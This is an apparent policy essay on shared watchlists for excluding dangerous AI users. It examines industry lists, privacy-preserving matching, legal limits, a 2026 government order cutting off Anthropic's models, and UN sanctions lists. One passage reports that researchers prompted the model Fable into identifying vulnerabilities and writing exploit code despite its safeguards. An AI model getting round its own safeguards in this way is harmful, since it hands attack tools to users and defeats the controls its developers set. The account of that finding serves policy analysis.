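**Lantern** is the closest model for a shared list of banned users. When a company finds someone exploiting children, it can send the other companies a "signal", which may include the person's name, date of birth and contact information, according to BSR, a consultancy that assessed the programme's effects on human rights. But most signals are not about people. The Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025* counts only 6,941 pieces of account information, or 0.7% of the year's signals.

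Lantern can catch people who return after a ban. Meta shared account names and web addresses connected with a 17-year-old in Brazil who appeared to have coerced girls into making abuse material. Roblox used this information to find other accounts linked to a user it had already banned, and Discord banned more accounts. In another case, Meta's signals led the payment company Block to close 18 Cash App accounts.

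Companies reported acting against about 31,500 accounts in 2025 because of Lantern. The real number may be higher because reporting is voluntary. The Tech Coalition doesn't report how many of those accounts belonged to innocent people, so the figure doesn't show how accurate the signals are.

To limit mistakes, someone must review each signal before a company uploads it, and a company that receives one must find a violation of its own rules before acting. When the suspected offender is a child, companies make extra checks and send the signal only to the platform directly concerned. An AI list would need a similar rule for teenagers who ask chatbots about violence.

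If a company closes a user's account, the user can appeal to that company, but only the company that uploaded the signal can remove it from Lantern. Companies removed 44,210 signals in 2025, including 453 with account information. The Tech Coalition keeps only the type and date of a removed signal, so it can't tell how many were errors and how many had expired.

The programme also depends heavily on a few contributors. Only 15 of the 31 companies shared signals in 2025, the number of account signals fell from the previous year, and some signals covered old activity that recipients had already dealt with. AI companies might have the same problem, because each benefits from the others' warnings whether or not it sends any.

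A company that finds terrorist material computes a fingerprint, or hash, from the file and adds it to the GIFCT database. Other companies compare new uploads with the fingerprints and decide for themselves what to do about a match. The database has no information about the users who posted the material, so it could help an AI company recognise a propaganda video but not the person who uploaded it. Anthropic joined GIFCT in 2025, according to GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026).

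The database's coverage has expanded over time. According to GIFCT (2025), it began with images and videos from groups on the UN's al-Qaida and ISIL sanctions list. After the 2019 attack on two mosques in Christchurch, members added recordings made by attackers, and later manifestos and branded propaganda. By the end of 2024, about 76% of the fingerprints labelled by type of behaviour were for material glorifying terrorism, and 2% were for credible, imminent threats. A list of dangerous AI users that starts with people who have tried to kill could likewise expand to include people who praise them.

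Members can mark whether they agree with an entry, but only about 2% of entries had any feedback, nearly all of it positive. That could mean the entries are accurate or that hardly anyone checks them. Only members have access to the database, so someone whose video is in it by mistake cannot look it up and must appeal to each platform that removes the video. Companies also delete material under their own retention rules, so the original file may be gone, which makes it much harder to tell whether the entry was ever correct.

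Mastercard requires banks to use MATCH, its list of businesses that banks have dropped. Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures Merchant Edition* (2025) gives 11 reasons for listing a business, including fraud, illegal transactions, insolvency and too many chargebacks (payments returned to customers after a dispute). A bank that drops a business and has reason to believe one of these applies must add the business to MATCH within five days. The entry can name up to five of the business's owners. Every bank must search the list before it accepts a new business.

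The search allows for different spellings, so "Lee" also finds "Li" and "Leigh". After a bank searches for a business, it can get an alert for up to a year if another bank lists that business. An AI list would need similar alerts, since accounts can stay open for years.

Mastercard's rules let a bank accept a listed business, but most payment processors reject listed businesses automatically, according to *Terminated merchant files* by the payment processor Stripe. Stripe gives the example of a business with 125 Mastercard payments and six chargebacks in a month, worth $6,250 in total. If its bank drops it, the business goes on the list for five years, even if it later wins the disputes.

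Companies have also disagreed about what the rules mean. Stripe describes a threshold of 1% of payments in one month, while Mastercard's 2025 rulebook uses 1.5% and refers to the previous three months. The Green Sheet, a trade magazine, reports that unclear wording led to inconsistent interpretations and predicts that the clarified rule will result in fewer mistaken listings.

A listed business can ask its former bank to remove it, and the bank must reply within 30 days. But Mastercard removes an entry early only if the bank made a mistake, or if the business was listed for poor card security and has since fixed it. A business that has solved its chargeback problem must still wait the full five years. Victims of identity theft can also be listed, because a criminal may have opened the account in their name. Mastercard tells banks to check carefully whether they are dealing with the real person.

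Banks can also use MATCH as a threat. Mastercard forbids them from using it to collect money over minor matters, and can penalise those that do. An AI provider could similarly threaten to list a customer in a dispute over an unpaid bill, so an AI list would need the same prohibition.

Lantern's approach is fairer to individuals, but BSR points out that each company needs trained staff to investigate every signal. A small AI company without such staff would probably refuse everyone on the list, as the payment processors do.

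### Why hashing does not hide names

Companies might be more willing to share a list if nobody could read it. One simple way is to hash the names, as GIFCT hashes videos. A hash function turns any text into a fixed-length string of characters. The same text always gives the same string, and there is no practical way to calculate the text from the string. The list-keeper could send out only the hashes, and each provider could hash its customers' details and look for matches.

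But anyone who has the hashes can find the names by guessing. Suppose each entry is the hash of a full name and a birth date. There are about 22,000 possible birth dates in a 60-year period, so someone who wants to know whether a neighbour is listed can try them all almost instantly. Trying every date with a million common full names would uncover much of the list. That makes about 22 billion combinations, and a single modern graphics card can test more than a billion a second, so it would finish in under 22 seconds.

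Adding a secret word to each name before hashing doesn't solve the problem, because every provider would need the word to check its own customers. Anyone who stole it could start guessing again. A hash function that is a thousand times slower would raise the guessing time from 22 seconds to about six hours.

Hashing also makes the spelling problem worse, because "Mohammed" and "Muhammad" have completely different hashes. A provider would have to hash every likely spelling of each name.

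### Comparing two lists privately

Private set intersection is a better method. It lets two parties find the entries their lists have in common without revealing the others.

Suppose a provider has three customers, Ana, Ben and Chen, and the watchlist contains Ben and Dara. A public rule turns each name into a number: Ana is 5, Ben is 12, Chen is 20 and Dara is 31. Each side picks a secret number, 3 for the provider and 7 for the list-keeper. To disguise a number, a side raises it to the power of its secret, divides the result by 101 and keeps the remainder. The provider disguises Ben's 12 as 11, because 12³ = 1,728 = 17 × 101 + 11.

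1. The provider disguises its customers' numbers and sends the results: 24, 11 and 21.
2. The list-keeper disguises these again with its own secret and returns them in the same order: 16, 29 and 82. It also disguises the two numbers on the watchlist and sends 38 and 92.
3. The provider disguises 38 and 92 with its own secret and gets 29 and 79.
4. The number 29 is now in both sets. It came second in the list-keeper's reply, so the provider's second customer, Ben, is on the watchlist.

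This works because the order of the two secrets makes no difference:

*(12³)⁷ = (12⁷)³ = 12²¹.*

The provider also has 79, which stands for Dara, but cannot tell whose number it is. The list-keeper has seen only 24, 11 and 21, so it learns how many customers the provider has but not who they are. With numbers this small, either side could find the other's secret by trying every possibility. Real systems use numbers so large that this is impractical.

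The method can handle very large lists. In 2019, Google introduced a password checker that uses a related technique to compare people's logins with about four billion stolen ones.

Guessing is now much harder, because the provider can test a name only by sending it to the list-keeper, which can limit the number of tests. But a provider with a billion customers needs a billion tests, so a dishonest one could easily slip in the names of non-customers. The list-keeper could prevent this by accepting only names that an identity-checking company has digitally signed.

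The method still needs an exact match, so it does not solve the spelling problem. It also does not make the list more accurate. If few people can read the list, an error such as including the wrong Ben is more likely to go unnoticed, so an independent auditor would need to see the names.

### Proving that you are not banned

Private set intersection still requires the provider to know its customers' names. Anonymous blocklisting lets a user prove that they are not banned without revealing who they are. Researchers developed it for websites that wanted to keep out vandals without blocking everyone who used Tor, a network that hides where people connect from.

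Nymble, which Johnson, Kapadia and colleagues introduced in 2007, splits information about each user between two organisations. The first sees the user's internet address and issues a pseudonym, but doesn't learn which sites the user visits. The second turns the pseudonym into a series of tickets for a particular site, without learning the address. The user shows the site a new ticket in each time period, and the site can't tell that two tickets belong to the same person.

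If the user misbehaves, the site sends the ticket to the second organisation, which returns a key that lets the site recognise that user's later tickets but not the earlier ones. The ban lasts only for a set time, such as a day, after which everyone gets new tickets. If the two organisations worked together, they could find out which addresses had visited which sites.

BLAC, which Tsang, Au and colleagues also introduced in 2007, doesn't depend on such organisations to keep users anonymous. Each user has a permanent secret number, and each visit has its own number. The user's ticket combines the two, much as in the example with Ben. If the visit's number is 12 and the user's secret is 3, the ticket is 11.

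To ban that user, the site publishes the pair 12 and 11. Every later visitor must prove that 12 combined with their own secret does not give 11. They use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The site never learns anyone's secret, and it can ban a user without knowing who they are.

In BLAC, the site's work grows in proportion to the number of bans, so long lists are slow. SNARKBlock, a 2022 system by Rosenberg, Maller and Miers, greatly reduces this work and lets websites combine their blocklists. AI companies could in principle use it to share bans without exchanging names.

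All these systems depend on each person having only one identity. A banned user who obtains another secret number can return unrecognised. Nymble used internet addresses because they are fairly hard to collect, but many people can use more than one. A system for AI companies would probably need an organisation that checks passports and gives each person a single credential. That organisation would know who everyone was, but not what they did with AI. It would also have to recognise people with two passports. Lending credentials would be as hard to stop as lending accounts.

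These systems ban people for what they did on an earlier visit, so they would not exclude a convicted poisoner who had never used AI. The credential issuer could refuse him a credential, but he would then lose access to every service that required one, even for help with bookkeeping.

Complete anonymity may also keep an AI provider from noticing that a user has split a dangerous project into questions that look harmless separately, because the provider cannot connect them. A reasonable compromise would give each user a different but permanent pseudonym at each company. The company could then track each user's activity over time without knowing their name, and other companies could still learn that the person behind a pseudonym was banned.

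### Legal objections

US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors not to deal with someone. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), dress designers had agreed not to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. The Supreme Court ruled that even if the copying was illegal, the designers were not entitled to join together to police it. An agreement between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to refuse to serve DeepSeek or Moonshot for copying their models would look uncomfortably similar, especially because DeepSeek and Moonshot are their rivals.

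A narrower list has a good antitrust defense. In *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925), the Supreme Court allowed cement companies to share information about builders who abused fixed-price contracts to get extra cement. Each company remained free to decide what to do with the information. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the Court held that excluding a business from a joint venture is not automatically illegal, and that the companies' market power and reasons can matter.

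A global watchlist is meant to make every AI company refuse the same people. A binding agreement between companies to do that carries much more legal risk than sharing evidence about people planning violence and letting each company make its own decision. A government could remove most of that risk by requiring the refusals by law, as governments already do with sanctions.

In the EU, a company needs a legal basis, such as a legitimate interest, to share personal data. Preventing fraud can qualify, and preventing an attack has at least as strong a claim, but the company must weigh that interest against the rights of the people concerned. Stricter rules apply to data about criminal offences. Article 10 of the General Data Protection Regulation allows its use only under official control or where a law with suitable safeguards permits it. In the Netherlands, for example, companies generally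 need a licence from the data protection authority before they can share a blacklist of suspected offenders. Hashing the names would not avoid these rules if the companies could still match them to their customers.

People also have some protection against important decisions made entirely by computers. In the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, the EU's highest court ruled that a credit agency's automated score can itself be such a decision if lenders rely heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to an AI list that produced automatic risk scores. Mastercard added a similar risk score, for businesses, to its service in October 2026, according to its *MATCH Pro*. Human review of each case would help an AI company meet this objection if the reviewer could overrule the list in practice.

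**Consumer reports.** The US Fair Credit Reporting Act, under which Sergio Ramirez sued TransUnion, covers organisations that regularly collect information about people for others to use when deciding whether to offer them credit, insurance or a job. It can also cover information used in some other transactions that a consumer starts. A non-profit that collects such information for its members can fall under the law. No court seems to have decided whether a list of banned AI users would count as a consumer report, but information about someone's character or reputation can.

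If the law applied, the list-keeper would have to take reasonable steps to make its information as accurate as possible, and would usually have to investigate a complaint within 30 days. A provider that refused someone because of the list would have to tell them so.

AI companies could avoid some of these duties by sharing information directly with each other, because the law exempts a company's report of its own experience with a customer. OpenAI could tell Anthropic about a user it had banned without producing a consumer report, but a central body that combined many companies' bans would have a weaker claim to the exemption. Such a body could instead follow the law's rules, most of which a fair list would need anyway. The duty to show people their files on request would be the hardest to accept, since a suspect could use it to find out what the companies knew.

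## Lists kept by national governments

A government can order every AI provider under its authority to refuse the same customer, but AI companies that agreed among themselves to do so could break antitrust law. The US, the UK and the EU already keep lists of people and organisations that companies may not freely deal with. They designed these lists mainly for banks and exporters, so it is not always clear whether an AI provider breaks the law by answering a listed person's questions.

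### What the existing lists forbid

| List | Who is on it | What it forbids | Does serving a chatbot count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Treasury sanctions list | Terrorists, drug traffickers, foreign officials, companies and state bodies | Almost all dealings, including services | Almost certainly |
| US Entity List | Mostly foreign companies, laboratories and state bodies | Exporting controlled goods, software or technology to them without a licence | Traditionally no, but the government took a different view in June 2026 |
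| US Denied Persons List | People and companies that have lost their export privileges, usually for breaking export law | Taking part in exports with them | As for the Entity List |
| UK and EU sanctions lists | Much the same kinds of people and organisations as the Treasury's list | Giving them money or "economic resources" | Unclear |

The Treasury's list is the strictest for an AI provider. The Treasury can fine a US company for serving someone on it even if the company did not know who the customer was. The ban also covers any business in which listed people together own at least half, so a provider can break the law by serving a company that is not itself listed.

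"Informational materials" such as books and films are exempt. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that an AI model and its answers arguably qualify. But this covers only material that already exists, and a chatbot writes its answer after the user asks, so a provider would be unwise to rely on the exemption.

The Commerce Department's two lists restrict exports. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a foreign customer use software over the internet is not an export, provided the customer does not receive the underlying technology or source code. Under that advice, a Chinese weapons laboratory on the Entity List could legally buy a chatbot subscription from a US company. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access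 Security Act, which would let the department control this kind of access, but the bill was still pending in June.

UK and EU law defines economic resources as assets that someone could use to obtain money, goods or services. A personal chatbot subscription probably doesn't count, but a large amount of prepaid credit that a listed person could resell might. The EU went further in October 2025 and banned companies from supplying certain AI services to Russian organisations.

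The man who went to prison for making ricin would probably not be on any of these lists. Yet in 2025 the US put several judges of the International Criminal Court on the Treasury's list, because it objected to the court's cases against Americans and Israelis.

Some providers' contracts go further than the law. In 2025, Anthropic's consumer terms barred anyone on the Treasury's list, the Entity List or the Denied Persons List. OpenAI's terms barred anyone with whom trade law prohibits or restricts dealings. Such a clause gives the company grounds to close an account but does not identify the user. Anthropic also has separate rules on location and ownership, which it updated on 12 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access*. These rules exclude far more organisations than the US government has ever listed, because they cover all of China.

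Identity-checking companies may already compare users with government lists. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5* reports that researchers found Persona, which verifies users for Anthropic and OpenAI, checking people's biometric data against government watchlists. The chat service Discord then dropped its plan to use Persona. The finding does not show that Persona runs these checks on Claude or ChatGPT users.

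### The order of 12 June 2026

The largest test so far of excluding AI users by government order lasted 18 days and did not involve a list of names.

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. It set up a voluntary scheme in which developers could show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. The order expressly ruled out a compulsory licence for new models.

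A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos had fewer and was available only to a small group of vetted organisations for defending computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable into identifying software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The government learned of the researchers' report.

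At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either model. The requirement covered anyone who was not a US citizen or permanent resident, wherever they lived, including Anthropic employees. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Lutnick also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

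Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, because it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its other models stayed available. The UK's AI Security Institute, which had been testing the two models for safety, also lost access.

### The argument over the danger

David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, said a trusted partner had shown that users could bypass Fable's safeguards and obtain a working cyber weapon. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only when it refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) contrasts this government account with Anthropic's, in which a tester had found a few minor flaws that the government already knew about.

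Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the decision before Congress in July. He said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk of spreading the model, and denied that a phone call had prompted it. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. The government has not published its evaluation.

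Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the result, also reported that it gave the task of exploiting the flaw to eight other models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. All eight produced the same demonstration as Fable. If this is right, the order did little to keep this particular ability from foreign attackers. The government may have feared that someone would extend the technique to reach Fable's much stronger hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that nobody had yet found a way to do so, but that it expected someone eventually would.

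Two days after the shutdown, 54 security professionals asked the government to lift the controls. They included Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, and Joe Levy, the head of the security company Sophos. Poireault (2026) reports in *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models* that they accepted that the models were good at finding and exploiting flaws. They objected that other models could do this too, so the ban took the best tools from defenders while attackers could still use other models. They also wanted the government to assess such risks through an open, scientific process.

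### How access came back

On 26 June Lutnick wrote another letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It lifted the licence requirement for Mythos for Anthropic's foreign employees, and for organisations named in an annex and their foreign employees. The named organisations were US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. This turned the ban on a category of people into an allowlist. For the next few days, approved organisations could use Mythos, but the version with more safeguards was unavailable to everyone.

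The government withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Bove (2026) reported that Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked more harmless programming requests.

Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and prompt warnings about serious misuse. It also agreed to share its threat intelligence reports before publishing them. Officials could use these reports to find candidates for a watchlist, although the company did not promise to hand over users' names.

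The administration cleared OpenAI's GPT-5.6, until then available only to approved customers, for a broad launch on 8 July.

### The lawsuit and the meaning of "export"

Legion LegalTech, an American company in San Jose that makes software for lawyers, relied on Anthropic's models and has some Canadian developers who work from Canada. On 23 June it sued the government, asking a court in Washington to cancel the order. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". The company argued that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers, partly because using a model over the internet is not an export.

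The department's theory relied on a US rule that treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the US as an export to that person's home country. For the rule to apply to Fable, the model has to be controlled technology, and answering a question has to count as releasing it. But a user never sees the model's code or weights, and Harvard Law Review points out that the department itself said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release.

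The department could reply that foreign companies can use their access to distill a model, as Anthropic has complained. But the rules on releasing source code to foreigners do not cover the finished program that a computer runs, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct the code from it. By analogy, being able to copy a model through its answers would not make every answer a release.

Rozenshtein considers a narrower theory, that some answers are themselves controlled technology because they contain information needed to build or use something like a hacking tool. This would suit a watchlist better than the theory behind the June order, because a provider might have to refuse to help a listed person with an attack but could still help them with bookkeeping.

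No judge decided between these arguments. Legion dropped its case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. Shutzer, one of the lawyers on the case, warned that every company building on American AI still faces the same threat. The government can make the same claim again, and an excluded user would have to start a new lawsuit.

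### What Anthropic changed in its data collection

There is only weak evidence that Anthropic began collecting nationality data so that it could obey such an order next time. HSF Kramer reports that the company updated its privacy policy to indicate that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, "presumably in an effort to comply". Anthropic's summary of the changes, *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, mentions only that the company may ask consumer users to confirm their age or identity. Gizmodo dates the new policy to 8 June, four days before the order, and an Anthropic engineer said the ID checks had nothing to do with Fable or Mythos.

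The checks would not have solved the problem anyway. Most US states' driving licences do not show citizenship, and foreigners living in the US on a visa can get them. A passport would be better evidence of nationality but would not show whether a foreigner was a US permanent resident, and the order allowed permanent residents to use the models.

When Anthropic launched Fable, before the government acted, it began keeping all customers' Fable data for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to get round the safeguards. *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models* (Masnick, 2026) reports that large customers had previously been able to negotiate for Anthropic to keep none of their data, and that the change put some of them off. A watchlist that relied on evidence from chats would meet the same resistance from businesses with secrets to protect.

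### What carries over to a list of names

The June order provides little evidence of how well a named list would work. Anthropic did not match anyone to an entry on a list, so there were no false matches to count, and nobody had to evade a block aimed at them personally.

It does show how a provider behaves when it cannot identify its users and faces severe penalties for serving the wrong ones. If the government had instead named 10,000 people and given Anthropic 90 minutes to exclude them, the company would have had no reliable way to find them either, and might well still have switched the models off.

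The Treasury's list hasn't had this effect, although it already applies to AI providers. One reason is that the Treasury considers a company's efforts when it sets a penalty, so a provider with sensible checks can tolerate some risk of missing someone. A law creating an AI watchlist should likewise specify what checks are good enough and give providers time to introduce them. Otherwise, the cheapest way to comply may be to refuse far more people than are on the list.

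A narrower order would also have spared most users. The legal rule Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia, yet he applied it to every foreigner. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the government has no proportionate remedies when it finds a security problem. Naming the intelligence services and their known front companies would have been more proportionate. It would probably have been less effective, because a spy would not sign up under his employer's name, although a spy could also have evaded a ban on foreigners by using an American's account.

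The Commerce Department could use the type of letter Lutnick sent to enforce a list of names. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has regularly sent such letters to chip companies, requiring a licence to supply specific customers who might be involved in weapons programmes. The department does not publish these letters. If courts accepted that using a model is an export, it could privately tell each provider whom to refuse, and those people might never learn why they were refused.

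### Whether a government should keep the list

A government has information that no AI company has. Its intelligence agencies may know that a chemist works for a terrorist group before the chemist opens a chatbot account. It can also require providers to refuse people on the list, so that no provider gains customers by ignoring it. Anthropic complied with the June order within hours, which showed how quickly this can work with closed models. People can also challenge a government in court, which is harder with an informal understanding between companies.

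These advantages depend on how the government uses its powers. The June order ended before the courts could rule on it. The government's information can also be out of date. By July 2026 the Commerce Department had not added anyone to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, according to figures from the Center for Strategic and International Studies that S&P Global cites. A new front company or terrorist cell could act before the government lists it.

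The most serious objection is that a government could use the list against its opponents. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that President Trump has taken control, without a law from Congress and in near-total secrecy, of who may use the most powerful models. The administration reportedly completed its voluntary scheme in early August but did not publish it. Without public rules, the article argues, officials could secretly give one political party access to the latest models before an election and deny it to the other.

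The Center is a left-leaning think tank that often criticises Trump, and its election example is hypothetical. But the administration's treatment of Anthropic gives the concern some basis. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. When the export order came, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said it proved the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. This does not prove that the order was retaliation, and the Center accepts that the action may have been legitimate.

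A secret list of individuals would be easier to abuse than the June order. The order cut off a huge number of people at once, so the protests began within two days. If officials had quietly told providers to refuse one journalist, few people would have noticed.

The government argues that it has to move faster than ordinary rule-making allows. Kessler told Congress that such letters do not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review applications for export licences. He also said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". A public rule takes months to write, and explaining the reasons for it could tell attackers which weakness to exploit. Kessler expects further rules on releasing advanced models, but pointed out that companies now know the government can limit access if they do not cooperate with the voluntary scheme.

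The need for speed justifies letting officials act first in an emergency, but not keeping the rules secret or leaving a person on the list indefinitely. Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe models, and in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) it asked for a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure, review by judges and possibly a congressional override. A similar law could work for a watchlist if it specified who could be listed, on what evidence and for how long.

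Even a well-run national list would bind only the companies that its government can punish. The US is in the strongest position because it is home to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A British list would depend mostly on whether American companies were willing to apply it to their British customers or feared losing the British market.

Using this power may also weaken it. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that the June cut-off gave US allies a reason to build their own models, and other countries a reason to rely on open-weight ones, many of them Chinese. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, thinks it would be wrong to read the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. He may be right about the motive, but a hospital or bank that lost access would still want a supplier that Washington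 could not switch off.

### If the US and China keep rival lists

Suppose the US list contains an Islamic State bomb-maker and a Chinese military laboratory, while China's contains the same bomb-maker and a Hong Kong democracy activist. If each country's providers refused only those on their own government's list, the laboratory could still use Chinese models and the activist could still use American ones. Providers in both countries would refuse the bomb-maker, but he could still run an open-weight model.

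One government's list cannot cut off a political opponent everywhere, which is good for activists. The same limit means that a national list works best at stopping attacks by people whom a rival government also wants to stop. Both governments have reasons to keep a terrorist from making a pathogen, but each may want its own military hackers to have the best tools available.

Governments could also use rival lists in trade disputes. In February 2025, on the day new US tariffs took effect, China put the American gene-sequencing company Illumina on its Unreliable Entity List, which it uses to restrict foreign companies' business in China. If China or the United States used AI access in the same way, the other would probably list more companies in response, and providers would spend their time enforcing trade policy.

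Companies that do business in both the United States and China would face conflicting orders. China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 forbids organisations from helping to carry out discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese citizens or companies, and lets those harmed sue. An American cloud company with customers in China could therefore break US law by serving a listed Chinese laboratory and risk a lawsuit in China by refusing it. Anthropic is less exposed because it does not offer Claude in China.

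Businesses elsewhere could choose whichever supplier screened its customers less strictly. RUSI notes that Singapore's national AI programme is building on Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's open-weight models, and that Huawei is marketing DeepSeek's models to customers in Africa and Latin America. A software company in Nairobi that built its product on one of those models would have little reason to check its users against an American list.

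## Whether an international body could run the list

A list kept by an international body could in principle reach every provider in every country. The UN Security Council and Interpol have circulated the names of dangerous or wanted people for decades, and since 2017 the Security Council has required every country to keep a terrorist watchlist. These arrangements are the best evidence of what happens when governments have to agree on names, though none was designed for AI.

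### How names get onto the UN terrorist list

One of the UN Security Council's sanctions lists covers people and groups tied to al-Qaida and Islamic State. Those listed face an assets freeze, a travel ban and an arms embargo, according to the Council's *Security Council ISIL (Da'esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Amends One Entry* (2026). All UN member states must enforce these measures through their own laws.

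Any member state can propose a name. It sends a statement explaining how the person supports al-Qaida or Islamic State, for example by raising money or recruiting, along with whatever identifying details it has. The person need not have been convicted or even charged. The proposal goes to a committee of all 15 Security Council members, who normally have ten working days to object. If nobody does, the name goes on the list. A member that wants more time or evidence can place a hold, which can stop the proposal for months.

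Governments use holds to protect their friends. India and its supporters spent about ten years trying to list Masood Azhar, the leader of the Pakistani group Jaish-i-Mohammed. China, which is close to Pakistan, kept blocking the proposal until May 2019.

The positions were reversed in 2026, when France, the UK and the US reportedly placed a hold on a request from China and Pakistan to list the Balochistan Liberation Army, which is fighting the Pakistani state. Security Council Report's *Counter-Terrorism* (2026), a briefing from an independent organisation that follows the Council, says the three countries found too little evidence linking the group to Islamic State or al-Qaida. Yet the Council had condemned one of the group's attacks in February, and the US had designated the group a terrorist organisation under its own law in 2025.

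The hold may have been correct under the rules. The list covers only terrorists who work with Islamic State or al-Qaeda, and governments disagree about whether the Balochistan group works with Islamic State. An AI watchlist would need much broader criteria, since someone planning a poisoning may belong to no group, and broader criteria would give governments more to disagree about.

### A short list that changes slowly

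The committee's monitoring team reported that the list had 252 people and 89 organisations in December 2025 (UN Security Council, 2026). The team was worried that the committee had added only one name that year. France complained in February 2026 that only one name had been added in three years. In March, the committee added two Iraqis accused of involvement in Islamic State's finances. The US, by comparison, added thousands of cartel members to its own database within a month.

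The list is short and omits some known members of al-Qaida and Islamic State. The monitoring team's report names three men active in al-Qaida's media operation in Yemen who are not on it. A man who oversaw some of Islamic State's funding until a drone strike killed him in August 2025 was not on it either. The UN estimates that Islamic State has up to 3,000 fighters in Syria alone, so a provider that refused everyone on the list would miss nearly all of them.

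Names can also stay on the list after governments have changed their minds about the person. Ahmad al-Sharaa, who once led al-Qaida's branch in Syria, became the country's president in January 2025, but the Security Council didn't remove him from the list until November. Until then, the committee had to approve each of his foreign trips separately, and it granted six exemptions in the last months. An AI watchlist with the same rules would have barred him from using a chatbot while he was president.

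Disputes about other subjects can also disrupt the committee. The Security Council agrees on the chairs of all its committees as a package. In 2026 it could not agree on a package because members disputed whether the committee on Iran still existed. Western members say UN sanctions on Iran came back into force in 2025, while Russia and China say they expired. Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) describes how the country holding the Council's monthly presidency took over the committees' urgent work, including new listing requests, while much of the rest was delayed.

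By August, a dispute over Iran sanctions had deadlocked the UN Security Council for a record eight months (Massoud, 2026, *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*). In September, Russia and China ended the mandate for independent monitoring of those sanctions (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*). The dispute left the committee that lists Islamic State members without a chair, even though all 15 Council members oppose the group.

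The UN list may already restrict AI providers to some extent. The sanctions prohibit services that help terrorist groups access internet platforms, and the monitoring team wants the committee to question internet, social media and satellite companies about how listed people use their services. It is unclear whether an AI model counts as an internet platform. The Security Council could settle that in one sentence of a resolution, without creating a new list. This would be the easiest international step, though it would cover only a few hundred names.

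### The Kadi judgments and the Ombudsperson

The UN put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its list in October 2001, and the EU froze his assets in Europe without showing him any evidence. He sued, and in 2005 a lower EU court decided that it could barely review a measure that carried out a Security Council decision. The EU's highest court overruled that decision in 2008. It ruled that it could not cancel a UN listing but could review the EU law that enforced one, and that this law had violated Kadi's rights to a defence, to effective review by a court and to his property.

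The European Commission then showed Kadi a short summary of the UN's reasons and kept his assets frozen. He sued again and won in 2010. The UN committee removed him from its list in October 2012, and in July 2013 the EU's highest court rejected the last appeals in the case. It held that judges must check whether at least one of the reasons for a listing has a solid factual basis. One of the reasons against Kadi was too vague for him to answer, and the authorities had produced no evidence for the others.

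An international AI watchlist would run into the same problem. If the EU required providers to apply it, European judges would want to see the reasons for each listing, and governments would often refuse to disclose them. Kadi spent almost 11 years on the UN list, and he remained on it for years after the courts first ruled in his favour.

The Security Council responded to this kind of criticism in 2009 by creating an Ombudsperson for the al-Qaida list. A listed person can apply to the Ombudsperson, who collects information from governments, interviews the applicant and recommends whether to remove the name. Since 2011, a recommendation to remove someone takes effect after 60 days unless all 15 committee members vote to keep the name or one of them takes the case to the full Council. Neither seems ever to have happened. Under this rule, a single government on the committee can no longer keep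 a name on the list by itself, though it can still block a new listing.

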